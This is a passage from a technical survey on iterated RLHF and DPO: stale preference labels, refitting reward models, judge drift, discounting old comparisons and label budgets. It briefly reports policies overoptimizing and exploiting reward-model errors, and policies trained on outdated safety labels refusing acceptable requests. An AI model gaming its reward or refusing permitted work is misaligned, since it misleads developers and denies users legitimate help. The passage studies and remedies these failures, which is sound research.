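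Old comparisons can also keep the rounds stable. Wolf and colleagues connect iterated RLHF to performative prediction, the study of models that change the data they are later used on. A reward model is performatively stable if training a policy against it and then refitting it to that policy's responses gives the same reward model again. Repeated refitting is guaranteed to converge to a stable reward model if, among other conditions, a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the policy's responses. Reinforcement learning often violates this condition.

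In the three-response example, suppose each round restarts from the old policy, uses the same KL penalty ($\beta \approx 0.30$), and has unlimited comparisons. The table gives the fitted $\phi$ and the true reward of the resulting policy.

| Round | Newest pairs only: $\phi$ | True reward | All rounds pooled equally: $\phi$ | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| 2 | −0.19 | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.64 |
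| 3 | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.29 | 0.67 |
| 4 | −0.30 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.67 |

When each reward model is fitted only to the newest pairs, it overcorrects for the previous one, and the policy swings between responses that are too long and too short. Pooling pairs from all rounds reduces these swings because each new round changes only part of the data. Wolf and colleagues also fitted reward models only to the newest pairs, but their policies improved after the first round and had not swung back by the fourth. Their reward models were presumably far less rigid than one with a single parameter. Pooling assumes that evaluators still apply the standards they used in earlier rounds.

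### Where each round should start

Starting each round from the latest policy saves computation but did worst in the experiments. The policies overoptimized in the first two rounds, and in the third and fourth their average gold score never rose above zero. When Wolf and colleagues used the same equal samples of comparisons but restarted from SFT, the policy improved in every round. Better reward models were therefore not enough to fix a policy that had already overoptimized. Wolf and colleagues attribute part of the failure to a loss of variety, since a policy that nearly always gives the same response rarely produces a better one to reinforce.

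The KL penalty offered little protection because it measured distance from the policy at the start of each round. The policy could therefore move further from SFT every round without being penalized for the distance it had moved in earlier rounds.

Restarting also has a drawback, because each round must repeat the progress of the last one. Averaging the parameters of the previous round's starting and final policies keeps some of that progress. This method improved steadily and benefited from the larger reward model, but it could not repair the runs that had overoptimized most. Developers who want to continue from an earlier policy would do better to choose a checkpoint from before its quality declined.

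### Updating after every batch

Rounds can also be very short. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026), Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared four schedules for training a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on up to 200,000 comparisons. A reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro simulated the human evaluators.

| Schedule | Responses compared | Updates |
|---|---|---|
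| Offline | Random pairs from the initial policy | One reward model, then one policy |
| Periodic | Random pairs from a policy replaced every 25,600 comparisons | Both retrained from their starting points on all comparisons so far |
| Continuous | Random pairs from the latest policy | Both adjusted after every 64 comparisons |
| Continuous with directed exploration | Pairs from the latest policy whose labels should be most informative | Both adjusted after every 64 comparisons |

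In all four schedules, the policy trains on responses it has just written, so offline training does worse because its comparisons are stale. The last schedule needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match offline training on 200,000. Fresh comparisons, directed exploration and a change to the policy update all contributed to this tenfold reduction.

The clearest evidence for freshness comes from comparing offline and periodic training, which use the same update rule and differ mainly in which policy generates the compared responses. Periodic training did much better, but its first refresh came after 25,600 comparisons, so at 20,000 it was still identical to offline training. This comparison therefore cannot show how much of the tenfold saving comes from freshness. Continuous training doesn't isolate the effect of freshness either, because it included the changed update and trained the policy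 on four times as many ordered pairs of responses per batch of comparisons as offline training did.

Directed exploration determines which pairs the evaluators see. For each prompt, the policy writes 16 responses, which form 120 possible pairs. A hundred small networks attached to the reward model predict the evaluator's choice for each pair, and the algorithm picks the pair on which their predictions vary most. If half of the networks give the first response a 90 percent chance of winning and half give it 10 percent, a label would resolve their disagreement. If all of them predict 50 percent, the pair is probably a tie, and a label would add little information.

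One prompt asked whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative. The least informative pair of responses was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", while the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral." Every candidate comes from the latest policy, so choosing pairs by disagreement cannot select behaviour the policy no longer produces, whereas it often did in the robotics tests by Hu and colleagues. Directed exploration also differed from continuous training in replacing the reward model's linear output layer with a small network, but that change alone did not help the other schedules.

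The third ingredient is a small positive constant $\varepsilon$, which Asghari and colleagues call an affirmative nudge. Without it, continuous training improved at first and then collapsed. Stopping early or lowering the learning rate avoided the collapse but gave worse results. Let $p$ be the reward model's probability that response $y$ beats $y'$. The algorithm trains on each pair in both orders, so apart from a term that keeps the policy near its recent average, the combined update is

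$$\big(p-\tfrac12\big)\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)-\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y')\big] + \varepsilon\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)+\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y')\big]$$

The first part depends only on the difference between the two responses, as in DPO, so both can lose probability. The second part raises the probability of both. It would average zero if the responses were random draws from the policy's full distribution, but the algorithm draws each token only from the five most likely ones, and many of its training pairs consist of the highest- and lowest-scoring of the 16 responses. The second part therefore probably works by keeping probability on text that the policy already tends to write. It has nothing to do with the age of the comparisons, but without it the policy could not have kept benefiting from them.

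Current human labelling contracts could not support this schedule. Collecting 20,000 comparisons in batches of 64 takes 313 deliveries, or six years at one a week. Developers would need evaluators who respond within minutes, or an AI judge. The experiments also used the same simulated evaluator to label the comparisons and to test the policies, so they do not show whether real people would prefer the results.

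### The projected thousandfold saving

Asghari and colleagues also project that a million comparisons with directed exploration would match a billion offline ones. They did not train on either amount. The projection comes from fitting the win rate after $n$ comparisons with

$$w(n) = 1 - \tfrac12\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

where each schedule has its own constants $a$ and $b$. Setting the two win rates equal shows that the number of offline comparisons needed grows as $n$ raised to the ratio of the two values of $b$. A tenfold saving at 20,000 comparisons and a thousandfold saving at a million imply a ratio of about 2.2. With a ratio of 2.0, the saving at a million would be 500-fold, and with 1.5 it would be about 70-fold.

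The projection also extends the offline curve to 5,000 times the largest dataset in the experiment. The formula assumes that offline training would eventually win almost every comparison. If its reward model is misspecified, its win rate should level off sooner, and no number of old comparisons would be enough. The experiment measured only the tenfold saving, and the true value of the projected thousandfold saving could be much larger or much smaller.

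### Updating the reward model without new labels

The method by Wang and colleagues updates the reward model on the policy's new responses but takes the labels from the reward model's own scores. This risks reinforcing the reward model's errors. Suppose it scores a confident wrong answer 0.5 points above a correct one. The wrong answer is then labeled as the preferred response, and a training step on that pair widens the gap. The ranking can improve only through what the model learns from other pairs.

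This easily goes wrong in simpler versions of the method. The table gives average accuracy on six reward model benchmarks, with new responses from two policies.

| Update to the reward model | Qwen2.5-3B policy | Qwen3-4B policy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.0% | 76.0% |
| More training on stored comparisons | 76.4% | 76.4% |
| Prefer the highest-scoring response to the lowest | 76.0% | 76.1% |
| Compare each score with the average of the sampled group | 69.0% | 68.6% |
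| Full method | 76.7% | 77.3% |
| Full method with the policy frozen | 76.4% | 76.5% |

Pairing the highest- and lowest-scoring responses did not help. Wang and colleagues explain that this version forces the two scores apart even when both responses are correct, so the reward model learns superficial differences. The full method instead uses a learned estimate of the policy's average score, and at first excludes responses that score close to that estimate.

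The full method gained only 0.3 and 0.9 points over more training on stored comparisons. With a frozen policy, the method did about as well as the extra training, so most of this small gain seems to depend on responses from a changing policy. The filter removes uncertain labels but not confident errors, because a badly overrated response scores far above the average. Benchmark accuracy may not reveal these errors either, since the test responses are not the ones the policy has learned to exploit.

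The Qwen3-4B policy with the highest length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was a new one trained against the final reward model. The policy trained alongside the reward model scored 53.3 percent, about 1 point lower, and the method that gives the reward model the policy's hidden states scored 52.0 percent. An AI model judged all these results, so fresh human comparisons would be a valuable check on whether the reward model has really improved.

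### Errors passed on through the reference policy

Iterative DPO has no separate reward model to refit, but it can carry errors from round to round in another way. Developers often use the policy from one round as the reference policy for the next. If $r_t$ is the reward implied by the comparisons in round $t$, and each round reaches the exact solution of its penalised objective, the policy after $T$ rounds is

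$$\pi_T(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac1\beta\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(x,y)\right)$$

With a fixed reference policy, only the last reward $r_T$ would appear in the exponent. Suppose wrong labels in the first round overrate a response by 0.2 points, and $\beta = 0.1$. The response's probability relative to any other response is then $e^2$, or about 7.4, times what it should be. If later rounds have correct labels, this error disappears with a fixed reference but persists with a moving one. With a moving reference, the same error in three rounds raises the factor to $e^6$, or about 400. Correct rewards also add up, so a moving reference can speed up improvement too.

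In *TPMM-DPO*, Fu and Xue (2026) tested three rounds of DPO on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. After each round, the policy wrote new responses and a 13-billion-parameter gold reward model labelled them. Fu and Xue flipped some of these labels at random. As a remedy, they set the reference to a weighted average of the parameters of all policies so far, rather than the latest policy, and learned the weights from the comparisons. The table gives win rates against the SFT model, as judged by GPT-4.1 nano.

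| Labels flipped | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 3, averaged reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.2% | 62.0% | 63.9% | 70.8% |
| 10% | 56.8% | 61.5% | 59.7% | 68.4% |
| 30% | 53.0% | 55.4% | 53.2% | 58.9% |

Standard iterative DPO improved in every round when the labels were clean, but it peaked in the second round when 10 percent of them were flipped. The drop after that was small for a test with 1,000 prompts. On prompts from a different dataset, however, the win rate fell from 57.4 to 51.1 percent, which is harder to attribute to chance.

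The pattern is consistent with label errors accumulating through the reference policy, but does not prove that they do. The direct test would be to combine fresh pairs with a fixed SFT reference, and none of the reported comparisons does this. The averaged reference also helped by 6.9 points when no labels were flipped, so it must do more than limit the effect of wrong labels.

Repeated DPO can also amplify a trait without any random label errors. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) first trained a small Qwen model to show a trait such as superstitious optimism. In each later cycle, the preferred responses came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original model, as if users always liked the newest version best. The optimism often grew with each cycle, sometimes to an extreme, when training continued from the latest model and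 also used it as the reference policy. It mostly did not grow when each cycle restarted from the original model. The only exception among these restarted runs combined a constant learning rate with a large dataset in each cycle, and its growth stopped after the second cycle.

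## Outdated judgments and record-keeping in oversight pipelines

Labels can go stale when evaluators change their minds, developers rewrite guidelines or replace an AI judge, or facts change. Collecting new comparisons in rounds doesn't fully solve this, because developers usually pool them with an archive whose labels may follow an older standard.

### Why importance weights cannot update a label

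Importance weights change how much each pair of responses counts, but not which response its label favours. Suppose the guideline for evaluators has changed but the policy has not, so every weight is 1. Evaluators preferred a refusal to a careful answer about drug doses 90 percent of the time under the old guideline, but prefer it only 20 percent of the time under the new one. A reward model fitted to the old labels scores the refusal 2.2 points above the answer, when it should score it 1.4 points below.

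A full correction would multiply the weight of each pair by a second ratio,

$$\frac{q_{\text{new}}(z\mid x,y_1,y_2)}{q_{\text{old}}(z\mid x,y_1,y_2)}$$

where $q$ is the probability that an evaluator gives label $z$. In the example, this ratio is $0.2/0.9 = 0.22$ for labels that favour the refusal and $0.8/0.1 = 8$ for the others, which restores the correct 20 percent. But computing it requires the new preferences, which are exactly what the reward model is supposed to learn.

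### Discounting old comparisons

If recent labels are more likely to be right, developers can give them more weight. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, do this with a method called Non-Stationary DPO (NS-DPO). They let the reward in the Bradley-Terry model, $r(x,y,t)$, depend on the time $t$ of the comparison. The goal is a policy that suits the preferences at the present time $T$. The loss is the DPO loss with a discount $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

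$$-\sum_i \gamma^{\,T-t_i-1}\,\log\sigma\big(h_\theta(x_i,y_{w,i})-h_\theta(x_i,y_{l,i})\big)$$

With $\gamma = 0.95$, a comparison 14 time steps older than the newest one counts about half as much.

Son and colleagues prove a bound on regret for policies that are linear in $d$ fixed features before the softmax. They assume that the reference policy covers every direction in the feature space and that each time step supplies a similar number of comparisons. The best policy's parameters may change gradually or suddenly, but the total distance they move must not exceed a known budget $B_T$. With $\gamma = 1-\sqrt{B_T/(dT)}$ and $n$ comparisons, the regret is at most of order

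$$d\,B_T^{1/2}\,n^{-1/4}$$

apart from logarithmic factors. If preferences eventually settle, halving this bound takes 16 times as many comparisons, whereas the usual $n^{-1/2}$ rate for fixed preferences requires only four times as many. If preferences keep changing at a steady rate, $B_T$ grows in proportion to $n$, and the bound grows with more data.

In a small synthetic test, preferences stayed fixed for 33 time steps, changed gradually for 33, and stayed fixed again. The total movement was about 3.1 with $d = 8$, so the formula gives a recommended $\gamma$ of about 0.94, but any value from 0.5 to 0.97 kept accuracy above 80 percent. Ordinary DPO did clearly worse. Training only on the last 33 steps eventually worked as well as NS-DPO but took longer.

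The language model tests used Llama-2-7b-chat. In one, the labels came from one reward model before a chosen date and from another afterwards. NS-DPO predicted the new preferences better than ordinary DPO, by up to about 20 percentage points, when the change was recent and affected most of the pairs. The two methods performed similarly when the reward models disagreed on 70 percent of the pairs or fewer. In another test, survey preferences moved gradually from those of the United States to those of Germany, Japan or Brazil. NS-DPO predicted over 60 percent of the final preferences correctly, compared with around 55 percent for ordinary DPO, and adding the date to each prompt barely helped.

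These experiments isolate the effect of outdated labels well, because old and new comparisons used the same kinds of responses. But Son and colleagues simulated all the drift and measured accuracy on held-out pairs, not the quality of new responses. In some tests, they also used the known date of the change to set $\gamma$, which developers may not be able to do.

### What a discount costs

Suppose a team collects 20 comparisons a week between a refusal and a careful answer. For seven weeks, evaluators prefer the answer 30 percent of the time. A new guideline then raises this to 70 percent, and the team collects labels for three more weeks. The table shows how close estimates come to the new share under different weekly discounts. The total error is the root mean square error, which combines bias and random variation.

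| Weekly discount $\gamma$ | Average estimate (truth: 70%) | Effective sample size | Standard error | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (none) | 42% | 200 | 3.2 points | 28.2 points |
| 0.9 | 47% | 184 | 3.4 points | 23.6 points |
| 0.7 | 57% | 107 | 4.4 points | 13.7 points |
| 0.4 | 67% | 47 | 6.7 points | 7.2 points |
| 0.2 | 70% | 30 | 8.4 points | 8.4 points |
| Last three weeks only, equal weights | 70% | 60 | 5.9 points | 5.9 points |

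A stronger discount reduces the bias from old labels but also reduces the effective sample size. The best discount here is around 0.4, but dropping the first seven weeks of labels works better. Discounting therefore makes most sense when the change is gradual or its date is unknown.

Discounting by age also affects labels that are still correct. If the same team has 200 comparisons about grammar, a discount of 0.4 reduces their effective number to 47 with no benefit. *PEARL* (2026) studies a similar problem, in which only some users' preferences change. In one of its simulations, three-quarters of users gradually reversed their preferences over three training epochs. By the tenth epoch, the adaptive method's average reward was 3.6 points higher than that of a method that kept using its old predictions.

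### Changed minds and noisy answers

People may answer the same question differently without having changed their preferences. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked just over 400 people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Over periods of up to two weeks, participants changed their answer to the same comparison about 6 to 20 percent of the time on average, and more often when the choice was difficult. Error rates for models fitted to individual participants were 16 percentage points higher in the least stable group than in the most stable one.

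Some participants relied more on their most important criterion over time. This could reflect careful thought or fatigue, and Keswani and colleagues argue that the two can't be told apart from choices alone. Giving recent answers more weight makes sense if people have reconsidered, but not if they are tired. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points to conditions that could help explain such changes, including time on task, breaks, workload and the content a rater has already seen.

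Developers can separate drift from ordinary noise by repeating comparisons both on the same day and much later. If an evaluator independently chooses one response with probability 0.9 each time, two answers differ 18 percent of the time, however long the gap between them. If same-day answers differ at that rate but answers a year apart differ 30 percent of the time, the probability has probably fallen from 0.9 to about 0.75. Developers should also record who gave each label, since a new group of raters can change the average without anyone changing their mind.

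New facts can also make a judgment out of date. An evaluator may correctly prefer an answer that names a city's mayor, and an election may later make that answer wrong. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) adds that immediate judgments can mislead when the consequences of advice appear later. A business plan may look convincing when an evaluator reads it but fail when the user follows it.

### When developers change the rules

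OpenAI changed its instructions to labellers during the InstructGPT project. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), labellers put helpfulness first when labelling the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations.

*Best Practices for Managing Data Annotation Projects* (2020) distinguishes updates, which only clarify a guideline, from modifications, which can invalidate earlier labels. It recommends putting the effective date in the guideline's title and file name. This makes it possible to find the affected labels later.

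Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, describe how safety labels at OpenAI become outdated as guidelines change. They tested a policy trained with outdated safety data, and it refused too many acceptable requests. Instead of relabelling the data, they added a second reward based on explicit rules:

$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{RM}} + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(x,y)$$

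Here $R_{\text{RM}}$ is the ordinary reward model's score. Most of the $\phi_i$ are a language model's estimates of the probability that a simple statement about the response is true, such as "the response contains an apology". Refitting the weights $w_i$ takes minutes on a laptop, so developers can update the standard without replacing the old comparisons.

The extra reward cut unnecessary refusals by about 10 percentage points and improved safety. This is good evidence that current rules can partly override an outdated reward model. The result doesn't show how much of the excess refusal came from the age of the labels, because a policy trained on current human labels also refused too often.

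Relabelling old pairs is the more direct remedy. *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* (2025) describes an automated method that relabelled Anthropic's helpful and harmless dataset under new safety rules. The paper compares reward models trained on the old and new labels and concludes that relabelling can improve on the original human judgments. But it tested the models on a public benchmark, so part of any gain could come from the new rules matching that benchmark better than the original instructions did.

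### When the judge is another model

AI judges can change without the knowledge of the developers who use them. In *QuantiBias* (2026), a study of bias in compressed language models, a Gemini judge gave different labels to the same answers in different scoring rounds, although the researchers had changed nothing. They made Claude their primary judge because it repeated 95.3 percent of its main decisions on 150 answers. They also kept the Gemini client at one version for later scoring and warned that the drift could affect comparisons between earlier Gemini labels.

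In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), 12 judges scored the same 12 essays at the start, middle and end of data collection. The study found no silent drift, but one provider withdrew a judge partway through, so no one could then use that judge to check its old labels or continue its series of scores.

When developers deliberately replace a judge, the newer version isn't always stricter or better. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three open models score research proposals. They recommend a different response to each kind of change between versions.

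| Change in the judge | Example | Recommended response |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly a shift in all scores | Qwen 3.6 scored proposals 0.33 standard deviations higher than Qwen 3.5 | Calibrate the new scores |
| A different ranking | Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones | Rescore the old items, or keep the old judge |
| Little distinction between items | Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93 percent of proposals the same score | Do not use the new judge |

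A uniform shift in a judge's scores doesn't affect a comparison if the same judge version scored both responses, but a change in how the judge ranks them can reverse the label. Even with Qwen, 37 percent of the proposals in the top 30 percent changed between versions, about 12 percentage points more than when the same version scored them twice.

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) uses a fixed set of human-labelled examples (anchors) to detect changes in the judge during continuous monitoring. The current judge regularly rescores the anchors, and a statistical test tracks the gap between its scores and the human ones. Changes in the policy can't affect the anchors, so a persistent change in the gap must come from the judge. The method detected a switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash in all 60 runs and never attributed it to the policy. Its false-alarm limit holds however often a team checks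 the results. A conventional test repeated after every observation gave false alarms in 75 percent of the runs in which nothing had changed.

When a pipeline's guidelines change, the anchors' human labels can also go out of date, so a judge that correctly applies the new guideline may appear to have drifted. Evaluators should relabel the anchors whenever a guideline change takes effect.

### What to record and test in each round

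To detect outdated judgments, developers need to know which standard each label followed and whether the software stored the judgment correctly, in addition to keeping the records needed for importance weighting. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) describes an experiment in which the program recorded a vote for response A whenever it couldn't read a judge's first verdict. The program had not saved the raw outputs, so the researchers couldn't tell how many recorded preferences were software errors.

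The table lists the main records, tests and remedies. The last column separates experimental results from inference.

| What is out of date | Record | Test | Remedy | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responses | Model version, sampling settings and response log probabilities | Reward accuracy on newly labelled pairs from the current policy | Label new pairs; reweight only if the policies are close | Experiments support new pairs; evidence for reweighting is weaker |
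| Reward scores | Reward-model version | Rescore a sample and compare the rankings | Rescore all stored responses | Experiment on a simulated robot; inference for language models |
| Human labels | Guideline version, date and anonymous rater ID | Relabel a random sample of old pairs | Relabel affected topics; discount if the change is gradual or undated | Discounting works with simulated drift; targeted relabelling is mostly inference |
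| AI judge's labels | Exact judge version, prompt, response order and raw output | Rescore anchors with current human labels | Calibrate, rescore or reject the judge | Experiments on detecting judge changes; effect on later policies is inference |
| Facts | Date of judgment and sources used | Check a sample against current sources | Relabel or remove affected pairs | Inference |

A reward model may be inaccurate on the current policy's responses because they are unlike those in the archive, or because evaluators now apply a different standard. Relabelling old pairs helps distinguish these explanations. If evaluators agree with the old labels about as often as they agree with their own when repeating a comparison on the same day, the unfamiliar responses are the more likely cause. If agreement is much lower, their standard has probably changed.

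These tests should come before each new round of reward-model training. Lambert warns that data often goes stale and is wasted when it doesn't fit easily into an existing training pipeline, so the records and software need to be ready before the labels arrive.

### Spending a fixed label budget

Suppose a team can afford 1,000 labels. Its archive has 20,000 comparisons between short answers, divided equally among ten topics. A new guideline has changed the preferred answer in two topics, but the team doesn't know which two. In 70 percent of its pairs, the current policy produces long answers, which the archive doesn't contain. The other 30 percent are similar to the archived pairs.

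For each topic and answer length, the reward model estimates one preference share, whose true value is 30 or 70 percent. The guideline raises the share for short answers in the two affected topics from 30 to 70 percent. The model's estimates for long answers are off by 20 percentage points before the team labels any. The table gives the total error averaged over the current policy's pairs, with the labels spread evenly across topics.

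| Use of the budget | Total error |
|---|---|
| No new labels | 19.4 points |
| Relabel 1,000 old pairs | 16.8 points |
| Label 1,000 new pairs, keep every old label | 10.7 points |
| Label 1,000 new pairs, drop old labels in the two changed topics | 5.0 points |
| Relabel 200 old pairs, label 800 new pairs, drop outdated labels | 5.4 points |

Relabelling old pairs alone helps little because it provides no information about long answers. Labelling new pairs helps with both problems because 30 percent of them contain short answers. This gives 30 short-answer labels per topic, enough to detect a 40-point change reliably. If the policy had not changed, relabelling old pairs and labelling new ones would be equally useful.

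Using the whole budget for new pairs gives the lowest error in this example, but we would still choose the split. It raises the error by only 0.4 points and directly tests whether judgments of the same responses have changed. Zhang and Yang provide some evidence that partial rescoring can work. With new scores for only 80 to 150 proposals, they closely reproduced the selection the new Qwen judge would have made by rescoring the full pool. However, human reviewers gave higher ratings to the proposals chosen by a simpler calibration, so agreement with a new judge does not guarantee better quality.

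Old pairs can also contain bad responses that the current policy rarely writes but that the reward model still needs to penalise. Mu and colleagues found that their first policy trained on human safety labels refused every acceptable request in the test set. Only a third of the acceptable requests in the reward model's data had included a low-ranked refusal. When they added a refusal to the data for every acceptable request, the next policy no longer refused everything. A team whose current policy seldom refuses could get such examples by relabelling old refusals under the new guideline.
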